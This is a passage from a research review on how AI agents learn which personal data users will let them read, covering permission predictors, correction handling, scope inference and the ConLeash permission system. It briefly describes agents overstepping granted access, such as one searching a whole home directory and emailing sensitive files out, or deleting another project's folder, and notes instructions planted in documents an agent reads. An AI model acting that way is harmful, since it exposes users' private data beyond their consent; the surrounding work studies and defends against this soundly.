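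The researchers suspect that the model treats a person's answers as evidence of how willing that person is to share in general. If most of the history comes from travel and health, where the person mostly approves, the model predicts approvals for finance too. If most of it comes from finance and shopping, where the person mostly refuses, it predicts refusals for travel. The prompt included the task and tool for each earlier decision, so the model could have separated the two groups of domains, but it apparently gave the domain too little weight.

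Using data from similar users doesn't solve this, because someone with an unusual pattern has few similar users. The network's suggestions were 99.5% accurate for the best-predicted fifth of users and 89.5% accurate for the worst-predicted fifth. The language model tended to follow suggestions even when they were wrong.

Wijesekera and colleagues had the same difficulty with Contextuals, and it affects the people who would benefit most from a good predictor. Someone who always says yes needs only a single setting, but Ana, who draws different lines for different kinds of data, would have to answer many prompts without one.

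The errors also vary with the type of data. Accuracy was 92.0% for requests involving a calendar but 76.4% for a cloud drive, where the predictor blocked 31.4% of the accesses people had allowed. For payment details it was right 59.1% of the time and wrongly blocked 87.5% of what people would have shared. It was too permissive in the social domain, where it allowed 23.3% of the accesses people had refused. Because the 7,563 decisions are spread over so many data types, some of these percentages must come from a few dozen answers or fewer. They still suggest that the predictor is weakest on payment details and cloud-drive files, both of which an agent needs to file expenses.

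### Predicting from a written statement

A history of decisions takes time to build. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short description in the user's own words could replace that history. They used phone permissions because most people have managed them before.

After removing low-quality responses, the researchers had data from 307 people in the US and the UK. Each participant wrote a "privacy statement" by answering four questions about sharing personal information, which took a median of 8.3 minutes. Participants then decided whether popular apps could use their calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone or photos. Some questions named only the app and the permission, while others described the situation when the app asked. The researchers collected 14,682 decisions and compared them with the choices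 language models made, first without the participant's statement and then with it.

Without the statement, models predicted the majority's choice fairly well, with six models matching it in 75% to 86% of tasks. Newer models weren't necessarily better, since GPT-5 matched it in 78% of tasks and the older GPT-4.1 in 86%. GPT-4o, the model that participants dealt with in the study, matched the individual user's choice less often, in 66.5% of decisions. Participants refused 56% of requests, so a program that always refused would have matched 56% of their decisions.

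Adding the privacy statement raised GPT-4o's agreement to 70.4% and Mistral Medium 3's from 67.4% to 69.9%. The effect again varied widely between people, from a rise of 54.6 points for one user to a fall of 33.3 for another. One person's statement-based model matched only 17% of their decisions.

The users who gained the most had often written a clear statement, such as "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs", and then acted on it. Some of those who lost the most had written a strict statement and then allowed most requests, or a permissive one and then refused most. Others had written balanced statements and made mixed decisions. Longer statements helped slightly. It made no clear difference whether people filled in a form or talked to a chatbot, or whether the questions were about phones or privacy in general.

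The statement changed the kind of mistake more than the number. GPT-4o's false grants fell from 16.4% of all decisions to 10.4%, while its needless blocks rose from 17.2% to 19.2%. Since participants refused 56% of requests, the model with the statement still allowed about 19% of what they refused and blocked about 44% of what they allowed. Wu and colleagues, using a history of decisions, found that 15.2% of refused requests were allowed, which is close to the rate here. Their rate of blocking allowed requests was about a third as high, but the two studies differ too much for a firm comparison. For Mistral, the statement doubled false grants on requests the researchers considered clearly unjustified, from 4.4% to 8.8%.

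Groschupp and colleagues also gave GPT-4o eight of each user's past decisions along with the statement. Agreement fell by about one point, false grants dropped by five to seven points, and needless blocks rose by seven to eight. For 71 users who had made specific comments on the model's earlier choices, adding those comments raised agreement by 1.0 point, and adding both comments and decisions raised it by 1.4. These gains are much smaller than the 10.8 points that Wu and colleagues obtained from one to four questions, but Wu and colleagues' model started from a lower baseline because it had only a rough description of the person. The statement may already contain much of what a few decisions would reveal. The eight decisions were also chosen at random, and may have had little to do with the requests the model had to predict.

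To measure confidence, Wu and colleagues asked the model to rate its own, while Groschupp and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to the word "allow" or "deny" in its answer. For GPT-4o, this probability was higher when more participants had made the same choice (a correlation of 0.51), but for GPT-4.1 there was no correlation. A threshold that works with one model may therefore be useless with its successor. When Groschupp and colleagues required complete confidence before GPT-4o could allow anything, it handled 64.3% of the decisions with no false grants in their data, but about 30% of the decisions it handled were needless blocks.

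### What people click and what they endorse

All these accuracy figures count a prediction as correct when it matches the person's own choice. A perfectly accurate predictor would therefore also reproduce approvals that people gave without thinking. If the agent is to learn implied scope, it may be better to predict what the user would endorse after considering the request.

While participants made access decisions, Groschupp and colleagues had GPT-4o make the same decisions using the participants' privacy statements. They then showed each participant up to eight of the model's choices, with its reasons, and asked whether the participant agreed. Of the 1,298 choices that received feedback, 611 differed from the participant's own choice on whether to give access at all. After reading the model's reasons, participants sided with it in 48.6% of those 611 cases, kept their own choice in 42.1%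 and were unsure in 9.3%.

The result depends strongly on which way the model had disagreed:

| The participant's choice | The model's choice | Cases | Later agreed with the model | Still disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Deny | 326 | 59.8% | 30.7% |
| Allow once | Deny | 65 | 64.6% | 24.6% |
| Deny | Allow | 220 | 27.3% | 64.1% |

Participants were more than twice as likely to accept the model's view when it was stricter than their own decision as when it was more lenient. Apparently, many approvals were careless, or the model pointed out something about the app that the participant hadn't considered. The difference fits the earlier finding that a refusal is better evidence of a person's wishes than an approval is.

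Groschupp and colleagues also calculated a more favourable score that gives the model credit for disagreements in which participants later sided with it. For questions that named only the app and the permission, the model's choices had matched the participant's in 71.0% of cases. Participants sided with the model in 54.9% of the disagreements they reviewed, so the researchers added 54.9% of the remaining 29.0%, which gave 86.9%. Across different kinds of task and ways of judging the model, they put its success rate between 79% and 99%. The calculation assumes that participants would have reacted the same way to the disagreements they didn't review.

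It also assumes that agreeing with the model after reading its reasons means that the model was right. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate correctness from persuasiveness. Participants read an argument for the model's choice but none for their own. The requests were hypothetical, and participants could change their minds without consequences. The 78.7% adoption rate in the field test by Liu and colleagues is similarly hard to interpret. People may have accepted the assistant's recommendations because the recommendations matched what they wanted, or because accepting was easier than choosing. They kept almost all of these settings after daily reminders, which makes the first explanation more likely, but people also leave settings alone out of habit.

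There are good reasons to predict what the user will click rather than what they would endorse. Clicks are recorded actions, whereas the system has to infer what the user would endorse, and the user may have no easy way to dispute that inference. A developer could also raise the endorsement rate by making the model's explanations more convincing without improving its decisions. Finally, a system that aims only to predict clicks can't use an inference about the user's real wishes to justify overruling a refusal.

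A system that predicts a user's decisions from earlier ones would repeat careless approvals along with considered ones, and even deliberate choices can change. Groschupp and colleagues asked some participants which permissions they had granted on their phones. In 77.3% of the 472 cases they could compare, participants had also allowed the access in the study. Part of the mismatch may come from the researchers counting "ask every time" as a granted permission. Some of the rest probably reflects people who would choose differently on another day, which limits how accurate any predictor can be.

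The difference between the table's rows suggests a compromise. An agent could treat a doubtful approval as a reason to ask Ana again, because people who had approved a request often agreed on reflection that it should have been refused. It should not override her refusal based on a guess about what she would want on reflection, because most participants stood by their refusals even after reading an argument against them. Ana would still be asked some unnecessary questions, since in 31% of the cases where participants had allowed access and the model had not, they still wanted to allow it after hearing why they shouldn't.

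Researchers could test endorsement better by asking people about the same requests a week later without an explanation, or by showing half of them an argument for the opposite choice. If people sided with whichever argument they had read, the 48.6% would mostly reflect persuasion, and an agent that learned from it would learn to persuade its user.

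## Turning a correction into a remembered preference

A program can predict Ana's answers from a list of earlier ones without knowing why she gave them. But to act on a correction next month, an agent has to store some kind of rule, and one remark is rarely enough to identify which rule. When Ana writes "you did not need my bank statements for that", she could be objecting to the type of data the agent opened, the amount, the task it was for, the fact that her employer would read the claim, or the agent's failure to ask her first. Working out which of these explains her remark is the attribution problem.

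### Five rules that fit the same remark

Every rule in this table forbids what the agent did, but the rules differ on later requests. The last four columns show whether Ana would allow each request. In the first three of these columns, the agent asks her before it opens anything.

| What she objected to | Rule the agent could store | One payment, for the next claim | Recent entries, for a letter to her employer about unpaid wages | Full statements, for a mortgage application | One payment, for the next claim, without asking |
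|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Never open bank statements | No | No | No | No |
| Task | No bank statements for expenses | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount | Open only the entries a task requires | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recipient | No bank data in anything her employer will see | No | No | Yes | No |
| Moment | Ask before opening statements | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent could start by asking whether it may look up one payment for the next claim. If Ana says yes, only the rules about amount and moment remain, and the agent can tell them apart by asking whether it may do this unprompted in future. If she says no, it can ask about the letter and, if she refuses again, about the mortgage. This takes at most three questions. The agent could instead list the five reasons and let her pick, which takes one question but works only if the real reason is on the list.

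The agent can learn what Ana meant from a second correction instead of asking her. Suppose it stores the strictest rule, "never", and later leaves the statements out of the mortgage application. If Ana complains, the agent learns that "never" was too strict, though the form was left incomplete. An agent that began with a looser rule would also learn from its mistakes, but each mistake could be another unwanted look at her finances. Until Ana explains what she meant, the strict rule is safer to store.

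Some permission systems can't express the right rule. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, which sorts each of an agent's tool calls by the scope of the input, the destination of the output, the sensitivity of the data and the effect, such as reading or deleting. These properties cover the type, amount and recipient of the data but not the task, so they can't express "not for expenses". People do make that distinction. In the answers collected for *PrivacySIM* (Wu and colleagues, 2026), the same user often approved a type of data for one app or purpose and refused it for another.

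### Choosing what to ask

In *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, Tonni (2026) counted how many rules remain possible after a user checks a memory setting against examples. In the prototype, an assistant remembers an event, such as the purchase of a desk for a temporary workspace, and the user decides when it may use that memory again. The user then sees one use that the setting allows and one that it blocks. For a one-off choice, there were six possible rules and 39 such pairs. In 36 of them, every possible rule blocked the second example, so seeing it blocked ruled nothing out. Ana's agent would make the same mistake if it confirmed her correction by promising not to send her statements to strangers.

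A question that rules out many possibilities can still leave the user's main concern unsettled. Tonni started with twelve possible rules for a preference that the user had stated explicitly, and tried picking the questions that split the remaining rules most evenly. Two such questions cut the twelve rules to three. The buyer of the desk wanted to know whether the assistant could use the memory for no recommendations, for the original task only, or for any task, and the three rules differed on that. A question about a different task left four rules open but settled whether the preference carried over.

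Three questions were enough to identify any of the six rules, and four to identify any of the twelve. Once permissions could expire or depend on one another, the number of possible rules rose to 25 and 77, and the agent needed up to five and seven questions respectively. Few people would answer seven questions about one remark, so an agent should probably ask only about differences between the rules that affect its next action.

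Twenty friends and classmates of the researchers tried a version of the preview. Each chose a rule, saw two examples and predicted what the rule would do in two new cases. Ten got at least one case wrong or were unsure, and none of those ten said the outcomes matched what they wanted. The mistakes went in both directions. The test had no comparison group, and half the participants finished within 41 seconds, so it shows only that people can misread a rule they have just chosen.

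A rule about a task also requires the agent to recognise the task when it returns. For example, the agent must decide whether a rule about "expenses" covers Ana's request for help listing work costs on her tax return. Tonni tested software on 24 pairs of fictional requests. In half the pairs, both requests belonged to the same task. Exact matching recognised three of these twelve pairs. A measure of textual similarity accepted 23 of all 24 pairs, so it failed to separate matching pairs from the others. A language model recognised eleven of the twelve and accepted no false matches. However, an AI model had helped draft the correct answers, so the language model's result may partly reflect agreement between models.

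### Storing the preference in words

Once the agent has a plausible rule, it can write it down in plain language. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, did this for writing assistants. An edit resembles Ana's remark, since the user changes what was wrong and leaves the assistant to work out why. Their method, CIPHER, repeats the same steps for each document:

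1. It converts the new document into an embedding and finds the most similar earlier documents, up to five of them.
2. It combines the preference notes stored with those documents and uses the result to write a draft.
3. If the user changes the draft substantially, a language model writes a note that best explains the changes.
4. It stores the note with the embedding of the document.

The user can read the notes and change them. If the user barely edits the draft, CIPHER stores the preference it has just used, as though the user had confirmed it. As with any silence, treating this as confirmation makes sense only if the user has seen the draft.

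GPT-4 played the user over 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails. The user's preferences depended on the source of the document, which the assistant did not know. For example, the user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a children's story for news articles. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, the best version of CIPHER cut total editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Its notes for summaries were closer to the correct preference than to any of the others only about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

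Gao and colleagues also tested two methods that inferred one preference for all documents. These methods helped on emails, but on summaries they caused more editing than no learning. One raised the total from 48,269 units of text to 57,915. Applying a preference outside its context can therefore be worse than having no memory, which is why CIPHER stores the document with the note. Ana's agent would need to store the expense claim, the statements it opened and her exact words so that it could reconsider its interpretation later.

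New feedback may conflict with an old note. *CAPTURE* (2026) describes an agent that recorded a preference for detailed technical explanations and weeks later finds a request for short summaries. The user may have changed jobs, want brevity only in some meetings, or have been sarcastic after a long answer. Someone else may have planted the request in a document the agent read. If Ana writes "just use whatever you need", she may be lifting the restriction on her bank statements, or she may be tired of questions about one claim. The agent shouldn't replace the old note until the meaning of the new feedback is clear.

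In *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), the agent treats a correction as a hypothesis until its observations confirm or contradict it. That approach suits claims of fact, such as the claim in Ana's remark that the task did not require the statements. If the agent found that her employer requires proof of payment, she would be mistaken about the task, but she might still not want the agent to open the statements. The agent should therefore tell her about the requirement and let her decide.

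### Learning over repeated rounds

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) combines questions before an action with corrections after it. The agent first searches its notes on the user. If the request is ambiguous and no note helps, it asks one question and stores the answer. After a correction, a language model decides whether the message contains anything personal, summarises it and finds the most similar existing note. If the two are similar enough, the model rewrites the old note; otherwise it adds a new one. A rewrite can lose the conditions attached to a preference.

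The researchers tested the agent on simulated household tasks for 40 users and simulated shopping for 20. Language models played the users, and fixed rules judged the purchases. The household preferences depended on circumstances. For example, one user normally drank black coffee but wanted herbal tea when drowsy. The agent first learned each user's preferences through repeated tasks, then faced new tasks without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agent learn again and tested it a second time. The table shows the share of test tasks that each version of the agent got right.

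| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the learning curves, agents that could ask questions did much better on the first attempt, while agents that received corrections improved steeply over repeated attempts, both at the start and after the change. The agent that could only ask improved very little after the change. It had confident notes, no longer recognised any ambiguity and stopped asking. On household tasks it finished below the agent with no memory. For agents that already received corrections, questions mainly prevented early mistakes and added only 0.5 points to the final household score, which is within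 the margin of error.

Liang and colleagues also derived a limit on the number of mistakes. If preferences change K times over T tasks, a share γ of the tasks is ambiguous, and the agent asks k questions with m possible answers on each ambiguous task, the expected number of mistakes is at most about

K + γT / m^k

With five changes, 1,000 tasks of which 20% are ambiguous, and one question with four possible answers, the limit is 5 + 200/4 = 55 mistakes. A second question lowers it to 17.5. The proof assumes that users answer truthfully, that each question eliminates its full share of wrong answers, and that a correction includes what the agent should have done. Ana's remark doesn't meet the last assumption, because she said only what the agent should not have done. The researchers also acknowledge that their system has no specific way to handle mistaken feedback.

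Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested less direct feedback. In their benchmark, MemPABench, a language model plays four users, each for 99 sessions over four simulated months. The users reveal their preferences only through reactions to the agent's behaviour. These preferences concern how the agent works, including how much it explains and whether it acts alone or asks first, and some differ between work and private life. Each user changes a preference five times, each time after a bad experience.

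Agents without memory chose the right behaviour 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. A file of notes that the agent read in full raised this to 59.2%. Three systems that searched a store of memories for relevant entries stayed at about 50%. In a sample of their searches, only 7 of 334 returned a preference that applied, compared with 60 of 111 cases for the file. In one case, every store contained a user's objection to an unprompted reminder, but one system's search returned the reminder without the objection. Similarly, if Ana's agent searched its memory for "expenses", it could find last month's claim but miss her complaint about it.

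The file also helped agents follow changes in preferences. They were right both before and after a change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% without memory. But when a preference differed between work and private life, agents with the file got both right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% without memory. In one case, a user asked in a private session to deal with tasks one at a time, and the agent stored this as a general rule and applied it at work.

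Such spillover also affects how agents use tools. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of traits such as thrift or impatience, then set them tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The models chose worse tool settings at rates of 38% to 83% with these memories, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral ones. The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke this fault, so it is probably less common in ordinary use.

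The system closest to Ana's situation is *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026), a coding agent that uses approvals, refusals and corrections to learn when it should check with the developer. Software enforces its strict limits, while the model reads softer guidance when it seems relevant. If a developer adds a rule in plain language, Hedwig shows its interpretation and waits for confirmation before storing it. A separate statistical model learns from each decision whether to ask about similar actions, including reading files as well as changing them.

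However, the evaluation covered only 11 file-writing operations, and Hedwig learned from invented decisions. After learning from an imaginary cautious developer, Hedwig prompted the developer six times and caught all four changes that a language model had labeled as needing a check. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, prompted twice and caught two of the four. For a permissive developer, Hedwig showed four unnecessary prompts and Claude Code showed none.

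### Preferences of taste and of access

None of these experiments measured whether an agent had learned which data a person would let it read. Gao and colleagues studied writing style, and Liang and colleagues studied choices such as drinks and laptops. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, extended this work to tone, length and tutoring style, using simulated feedback and no memory of the individual user. MemPABench comes closer because it includes preferences about asking first, but these concern how the agent works rather than which data it may read.

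A wrong guess about style does little harm, because the user can reject the summary and ask for another. But once the agent has wrongly read a bank statement or sent it to someone, a better note about the user's preferences will protect only later statements. Being right seven times in ten might be tolerable for an agent that fetches drinks, but would be unacceptable for one that handles medical papers.

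A user also notices the wrong drink at once, whereas an unwanted read leaves little trace. Liang and colleagues prove a limit of one mistake per change of preference, but that limit depends on the user correcting the first mistake. If Ana notices and objects to one unwanted read in ten, her agent will make ten on average before she first corrects it.

Agents in the household tests learned mostly from corrections. Each correction follows a mistake, though, so an agent learning about data access would have to rely more on questions, which were less informative. To avoid this, the agent could list what it intends to open. Ana could then say "you don't need my bank statements for that" before the agent had read them, and it would learn as much as it did from her original complaint. This depends on her reading the list, which many people wouldn't do.

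*Who Remembers What?* (2026) does test access. The researchers plant private files with neutral names, such as a half-completed loan application called "form.txt", in an agent's workspace. They then measure how often the agent opens the files and whether private facts reach its memory. Survey answers determine which categories are private for each simulated user, so the same kind of file can be off limits for one and acceptable for another. But a survey answer about a category doesn't show which tasks would justify opening the file, the part of Ana's correction that was hard to interpret.

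No published study appears to have followed real people's decisions about an AI agent's access to their data over many sessions. Salerno and colleagues' overview of permission research includes Hedwig, the predictor by Wu and colleagues and the experiment by Yan, none of which followed real users from one session to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found a wider imbalance in the 435 works it classified, with more research on storing and retrieving what agents remember than on controlling or revoking it.

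Long studies are also hard to run. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), controlled trials of how people interact with AI typically last only weeks, outside events can distort field studies, and simulations cover long periods but don't observe real people. The closest field evidence on data access is still the phone study by Wijesekera and colleagues, whose participants never experienced the consequences of a wrong guess.

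## How far a single approval should extend

When Ana approves a request, the agent has to guess how much she approved, just as it has to guess her reason when she corrects it. Suppose the agent had first asked about one hotel receipt on her drive instead of the whole receipts folder, and Ana had said yes. Her yes covers that file, but she may also have meant the receipts beside it, or wanted the agent to get on with the claim using whatever it found. If the agent applies her yes to cases she did not mean to allow, it overgeneralises and makes false grants, but if it applies her yes only to that file, it will soon have to ask about the next receipt.

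At least four scopes fit her answer, each containing the one before:

- the one file;
- its folder, which holds 20 files;
- the whole drive, with 2,000 files;
- all her connected accounts, with 100,000 items.

Assume that exactly one of these is the set of data Ana would let the agent read for her expenses. Before she answers, the agent gives them weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These invented weights represent an agent that favours narrow scopes without ruling out broad ones.

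### When the agent chose the file

Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability of Ana's answer if that scope were the true one, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the agent picked the receipt and Ana answers accurately, she would say yes whichever scope is true, because all four contain the file. The agent therefore multiplies every weight by 1, and the weights stay at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It now knows that it may read this receipt, but it has learned nothing about where the boundary lies.

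Next the agent asks about a second file in the same folder. Ana would refuse if she had meant only the first file, so a yes eliminates that scope. The other three weights add up to 0.6, and dividing by 0.6 gives 50% for the folder, 33% for the drive and 17% for all accounts. Her second approval made the broadest scope more likely than it was at the start. Approvals for the other 18 files in the folder would not change these probabilities, since Ana would approve them under any of the three remaining scopes. If the agent then asked about a file elsewhere on the drive and Ana approved that too, the probabilities would be 67% for the drive and 33% for all accounts.

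Approvals can never lower that last figure, because an approval rules out only the scopes that exclude the approved item, and the broadest scope includes everything. A refusal rules out every scope that includes the refused item. If Ana refuses the second file in the folder, the folder, the drive and the accounts are all ruled out, leaving only the single file. If she refuses a file elsewhere on the drive, the single file has 57% of the weight and the folder 43%.

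An agent that asks only when it expects Ana to say yes learns little about her limits. Its questions may annoy her less, but they are the least likely to lead to a refusal that would rule out the broad scopes.

Ana's refusal of the medical folder, which is also on her drive, would rule out both the drive and the accounts as scopes, but only because the agent's list has no scope such as "the drive, except anything medical". If the list included that scope, the refusal wouldn't rule it out, and the agent might go on to read her private letters. The agent can't learn a rule that is missing from its list, which has only four nested scopes.

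Real answers are also less accurate than this. If Ana approved 88.9% of wanted files and 78.2% of unwanted ones, the rates that Wu and colleagues found, her yes to the second file would lower the weight of the one-file scope only from 40% to 37%. A no would raise it to 57% instead of 100%.

### When Ana chose the file

Suppose instead that Ana writes "you can use things like this" and attaches the hotel receipt. Now her choice of file is itself evidence. If she were willing to share all 100,000 items, she could have attached any of them, and the chance of her picking this one at random would be 1 in 100,000. If she were willing to share only this file, she had nothing else to attach. So the agent divides each weight by the size of its scope:

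- one file: 0.4 / 1 = 0.4
- folder: 0.3 / 20 = 0.015
- drive: 0.2 / 2,000 = 0.0001
- all accounts: 0.1 / 100,000 = 0.000001

The results add up to 0.415101. The single file now has 0.4 / 0.415101, or 96.4%, of the weight, and the folder has almost all the rest.

Psychologists who model how people generalise from examples call it strong sampling when the user picks the file and weak sampling when the agent does. They call the preference for small scopes under strong sampling the size principle. With several independent examples, the agent applies this principle by dividing each scope's weight by the scope's size once per example. The table compares the two cases when the second file comes from the same folder as the first.

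| Scope | Starting weight | Agent asked: after one yes | Agent asked: after two | Ana chose: after one file | Ana chose: after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One file | 40% | 40% | 0% | 96.4% | 0% |
| Folder | 30% | 30% | 50% | 3.6% | 99.99% |
| Drive | 20% | 20% | 33% | 0.02% | 0.007% |
| All accounts | 10% | 10% | 17% | 0.0002% | under 0.00001% |

If Ana chooses the example files, each additional one from the folder lowers the odds that her approval covers the whole drive rather than just the folder by a factor of 100, because the drive is 100 times larger. Her approval of the same files doesn't change those odds if the agent chose them.

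The 96% depends on the assumption that Ana picked the file at random from everything she would share, which will often be false. If she attached the hotel receipt because this month's claim needs it, she would have attached it whichever scope was true, and the weights stay at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing by size makes sense only if she offered the receipt as an example of what the agent may read.

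Examples can also make the agent far too confident. If Ana's second example were a train ticket saved elsewhere on the drive, only the drive and the accounts would contain both files, and the drive would get 99.98% of the weight. The agent would then have access to 2,000 files, including the medical papers, because of two travel documents. The problem is again the list of scopes. Suppose the agent also considered "receipts and tickets, wherever they are", which covers 200 items, and gave it the same starting weight as the drive. Both scopes fit the two examples, but the drive is ten times larger, so the narrower rule is 100 times more likely after two examples. If the agent had chosen the two files itself, the two rules would still be equally likely.

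Ana may not expect her agent to reason like this. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, tested whether people follow the size principle when judging from examples what else has a property. People followed it more often when the strong-sampling assumption was explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but not consistently. Someone who attaches one receipt might well assume that the agent will take it to mean receipts in general.

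Most approvals answer prompts about files the agent chose. If the agent mistook those approvals for examples Ana had chosen, it would infer too narrow a scope and ask for permission too often. Treating Ana's own example as an answer to a prompt would leave too much weight on broad scopes. To avoid both mistakes, the agent would have to record who proposed each file along with the approval.

### Letting the user choose the breadth

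The agent can avoid most of this inference by asking Ana whether her approval covers the receipt, the folder or the whole drive. If she picks the folder, the agent learns from one answer that her approval doesn't extend to the rest of the drive, which it could not learn from 20 approvals of individual receipts.

Some systems let users do this in advance. In *AC4A*, applications arrange their data in trees, and the user creates a permission on a dashboard by picking a point in the tree, a value and an action. The user can also describe the permission in ordinary words and check a language model's draft. But Ana doesn't know in advance which branches the expense claim will need.

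ConLeash, Li and colleagues' system, offers the choice when the agent needs the data. It sits between the agent and its outside tools, which connect through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Without ConLeash, a typical program stores "Always Allow" against the tool's name. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs to search the user's files for prices to answer a customer's question about a product. The user, tired of prompts, clicks "Always Allow" for file search. Later in the same job, the agent searches the user's entire home directory, finds sensitive files and emails them out. The program allows this because file search and email are both already approved.

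ConLeash handles the same job in five steps.

1. **Describe the call.** A language model sorts each tool call by its four properties: source, destination, sensitivity and effect. For the price search, the source is the sales folder, the destination is the agent's own working context, the data is not sensitive and the effect is reading.
2. **Compare it with earlier approvals.** The software checks whether the call lies within a rule that the user has already approved.
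3. **Refer crossings to the user.** No rule covers the first search, so ConLeash asks.
4. **Offer scoped options.** The user can allow searches in the current file only or anywhere in the sales folder, and picks the folder.
5. **Store the choice as a rule.** Later searches in the sales folder run without a question. When the agent tries to search the home directory, ConLeash asks again, and if the user widens the permission, that choice becomes a rule too.

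The comparison in step 2 is a containment test. With ⊑ meaning "lies within", a call passes only if it is inside the rule on all four properties:

call ⊑ rule ⇔ source ⊑ source′ and destination ⊑ destination′ and sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ and effect ⊑ effect′

A single file lies within its folder, and the folder within the local disk. Permission to read and write includes reading, but permission to read doesn't include writing. If Ana had approved reading the receipts folder, her agent could open another receipt there but would have to ask before deleting one or sending one to her employer. When several rules cover a call, ConLeash follows the most specific one, and if the most specific rules disagree, it asks the user.

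Users can also write prohibitions in their own words, such as never sending files from outside the project folder to external recipients. A language model translates these into rules that no later approval can override. In the example, the agent compresses a sensitive file from the home directory and tries to email the archive. ConLeash keeps the "sensitive" label on the data through compression, so it blocks the email without asking the user.

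Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to keep boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan. The home-directory search is an example of such a change, because the agent had switched to a different way of doing the same task.

### Why the choice stays with the user

Li and colleagues considered having the software work out how broadly each decision should apply. The simplest method stores each decision exactly as the user made it, but an agent's calls vary in small ways, such as a new file name, so the list of rules would keep growing and the user would keep getting prompts. Ideally, they write, the software would find the smallest set of rules that gives the same answers the user gave to every past call. For example, it would merge approvals for two files in one folder into a single rule for the folder.

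The calculation with Ana's receipts suggests a problem with that ideal. If she has only approved requests, a single rule that allows everything also agrees with all her past answers, and no set of rules is smaller. Preferring fewer rules therefore gives the software no reason to limit access to the folder. In practice, ConLeash lists a few wider versions of the current call and lets the user pick one, so the user sets the limit that past approvals can't provide.

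*Pincer* (2026) gives this job to a language model, a "digital twin" that learns the user's unwritten policies from past behaviour. When the agent reaches the edge of what it may access, the twin answers the permission request in the user's place. Most of its input is text the user has authorised, such as prompts and earlier grants, which makes it harder for an attacker to mislead. The user has to answer fewer questions than with a menu. But to the extent that the twin learns from grants, it faces the same difficulty as Ana's agent. The limit on how far it generalises has to come from its general assumptions about what people accept, and the predictors Wu and colleagues tested were weakest for people with unusual boundaries.

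### Testing ConLeash

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 984 sequences containing 3,538 tool calls, using 13 real tool servers, including ones for Slack and Gmail. A language model wrote the sequences and the researchers reviewed them. In 640 sequences the agent starts within an approved boundary and later crosses it, in 141 it breaks a stated prohibition, and in 203 it stays within bounds.

ConLeash made the right decision on 98.2% of the calls. It flagged all 1,440 boundary crossings and let 98.3% of the permitted calls through without asking the user. It also stopped 341 of the 356 calls that broke a prohibition. It got every call right in 82.6% of the sequences that used tools from several servers, compared with 96.1% of those that used a single server. Most of the mistakes in the multi-server sequences were unnecessary prompts, which arose when the language model classified a later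 call more strictly than the one the user had approved.

The benchmark tests ConLeash against its own definition of a boundary. The researchers determined the correct answer for each call by simulating ConLeash's decision procedure with an imaginary user who always granted a standing permission of a set breadth. The results are good evidence that ConLeash applies its rules consistently, but they don't show whether a real user would have welcomed the calls it let through.

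The researchers then replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies, with 1,435 tool calls. They identified 291 crossings, again by their own definition. ConLeash detected 278 of them (95.5%), Claude Code's auto mode detected six, and "Always Allow" detected none. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, this result counts less against auto mode than it might seem to, because auto mode looks for operations that are dangerous in themselves and has no record of what the user agreed to. For example, it allowed an agent working on one project to delete a folder belonging to another, since deleting a local file is an ordinary operation.

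The 291 crossings average about six per session, a rough estimate of how many questions these developers would have to answer under narrow boundaries. The developers may have wanted some of the crossings, since the labels show only that a call went beyond an earlier approval.

In the user study, 16 people each spent about an hour on nine tasks, six of which compared ConLeash with ordinary prompts. Participants granted standing permissions in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of the tool calls based on earlier choices. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

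People seemed more willing to grant a lasting permission when they could limit it. But only three of the 16 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they had used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Someone who wants the prompts to stop has a reason to pick the widest option on any menu, and the 46.3% doesn't distinguish permission for one folder from permission for the whole disk. A researcher also joined every session by video call, which may have led participants to judge the new system more favorably.

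Participants in the study also considered four imagined cases in which an "Always Allow" had led to something the user did not intend. Most said they would not have expected the outcome, and the median concern was five out of five. The cases were chosen to be alarming, but the answers suggest that people who click "always" often have a narrower permission in mind than the one the software stores.

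### Where the scopes don't fit

Every decision ConLeash makes depends on the language model's description of the call. Under the same rules, the same description always gets the same answer, but if the model describes a bank statement as harmless data, the software will apply the wrong rule. Generating the description also took 4.69 seconds per call in the tests, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for checking the rules, though Li and colleagues expect that preparing descriptions in advance would remove most of the delay.

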